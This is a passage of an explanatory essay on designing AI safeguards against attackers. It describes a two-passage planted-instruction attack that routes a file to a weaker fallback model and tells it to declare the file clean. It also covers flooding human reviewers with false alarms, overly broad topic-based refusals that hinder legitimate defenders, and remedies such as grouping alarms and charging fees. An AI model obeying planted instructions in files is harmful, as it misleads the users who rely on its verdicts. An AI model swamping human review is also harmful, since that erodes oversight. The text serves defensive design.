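A fallback could also help an attacker who plants two passages in a file. One would set off the safeguard and move the file to a weaker model, and the other would tell that model to declare the file clean. The weaker model might obey an instruction that the stronger one would ignore. In McCauley and colleagues' tests at medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 resisted planted instructions 97.2% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

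A developer can avoid this by choosing a fallback that is weak at the dangerous skill but strong at everything else, including resisting manipulation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was roughly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 to malicious attacks on agents. Moving a request from one to the other should therefore give little help to someone planting instructions.

The response should also be visible to the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard it at first hid from Fable 5's users affected only about 0.03% of traffic. But if an outsider could trigger a hidden restriction in someone else's session, the victim might use the worse results for weeks without suspecting anything. A visible fallback gives the victim a reason to look for planted text.

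Developers can also vary the response according to who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on hacking and biology, while organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This could spare a company that analyses malware many unnecessary refusals. It also makes an approved organization's account a more attractive target for theft, and small teams may find it harder to get approval.

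Segal, Linder and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that refusals based on broad topics hinder legitimate defenders and fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it up. They propose judging requests by their content instead. A guardrail that did this well would be less likely to stop at a weapons request unrelated to the user's task.

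Milder responses rarely deter someone who plants text, because writing it costs almost nothing and even a small gain makes it worthwhile. They mostly limit the damage. In markets, where moving the signal costs money, a graded response can make the attack unprofitable. Phillips's option paid $20 million for any rate below 12.50, so the last thousandth of a rand was worth the whole amount. Suppose the payment had instead grown steadily from zero at 12.50 to $20 million at 12.25. Touching 12.499 would then have paid

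$20 million × (12.50 − 12.499) / (12.50 − 12.25) = $80,000,

which is far less than the millions that Phillips risked losing on the trades. European exchanges soften their response in a similar way when they hold a short auction instead of halting trade. A smoother option would be a different product, though, and some buyers want a bet on one exact level.

### When false alarms fill the queue

Most of these defences eventually send difficult cases to a person, which gives attackers a new target. ESET warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

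Suppose two reviewers can clear 100 alarms a day between them, and 80 normally arrive. If an attacker adds *f* false alarms a day, the backlog after *d* days is

*d* × (80 + *f* − 100)

whenever *f* is above 20. Once the attack stops, the reviewers have room to clear only 20 old alarms a day:

| False alarms added each day | Backlog after five days | Days needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
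| 50 | 150 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 400 | 20 |
| 200 | 900 | 45 |

With 100 false alarms a day, a genuine alarm that arrives at the end of the fifth day waits four days for a decision, and the reviewers need almost three more weeks to catch up. If each review takes six minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the 500 false alarms cost $3,000 to review. The attacker might produce them with a short program. Hiring two more reviewers would absorb 100 extra alarms a day, but the attacker can double the false alarms more easily than the company can double its staff.

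Reviewers can keep up by spending less time on each alarm, but they will then miss more. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused a dangerous command less often once they had answered many permission requests. Professional reviewers should do better, but an attacker can send the important file when they are most tired.

The easiest remedy is to group similar alarms. If the attacker's 100 daily alarms come from slight variations of five texts, reviewers can make five decisions and stay within their capacity. The comment that Fetterman found word for word in ten scripts would need only one decision. An attacker can have a language model rewrite the text each time, so the software should also group files by what their code does.

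Reviewers can also deal with the most serious alarms first. They should rank alarms by evidence that is harder to fake, such as the number of computers a package is already on or what it did in a sandbox, rather than by how alarming the text sounds, which the attacker controls. But under a strict ranking, attackers can avoid review by keeping their alarms near the bottom, so reviewers should save some time for a random sample of the lower-ranked alarms. If 180 alarms arrive and they review the top 90 plus 10 chosen at random from the rest, every low-ranked alarm still has an 11% chance of being reviewed that day.

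A service could also charge for alarms. If a publisher paid $6 each time one of its packages needed a review, 100 false alarms a day would cost an attacker $600 a day, while an honest publisher with one false alarm would barely notice the fee. The service could refund the fee when the alarm was clearly its own mistake, but not when someone had planted the text that triggered it, or attackers would get a refund for every false alarm. Charging could work on a site where publishers have accounts, but not for text in a stranger's email or on a public web page, because the service would have no one to bill.

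The company can also make waiting less harmful. When a new version of a package is stuck in the queue, the company's programmers can usually keep using the old one. An attacker who sends hundreds of false alarms then only delays some updates. Keeping the old version works poorly when the update fixes a security flaw that hackers are already exploiting, so those updates should go to the front of the queue.
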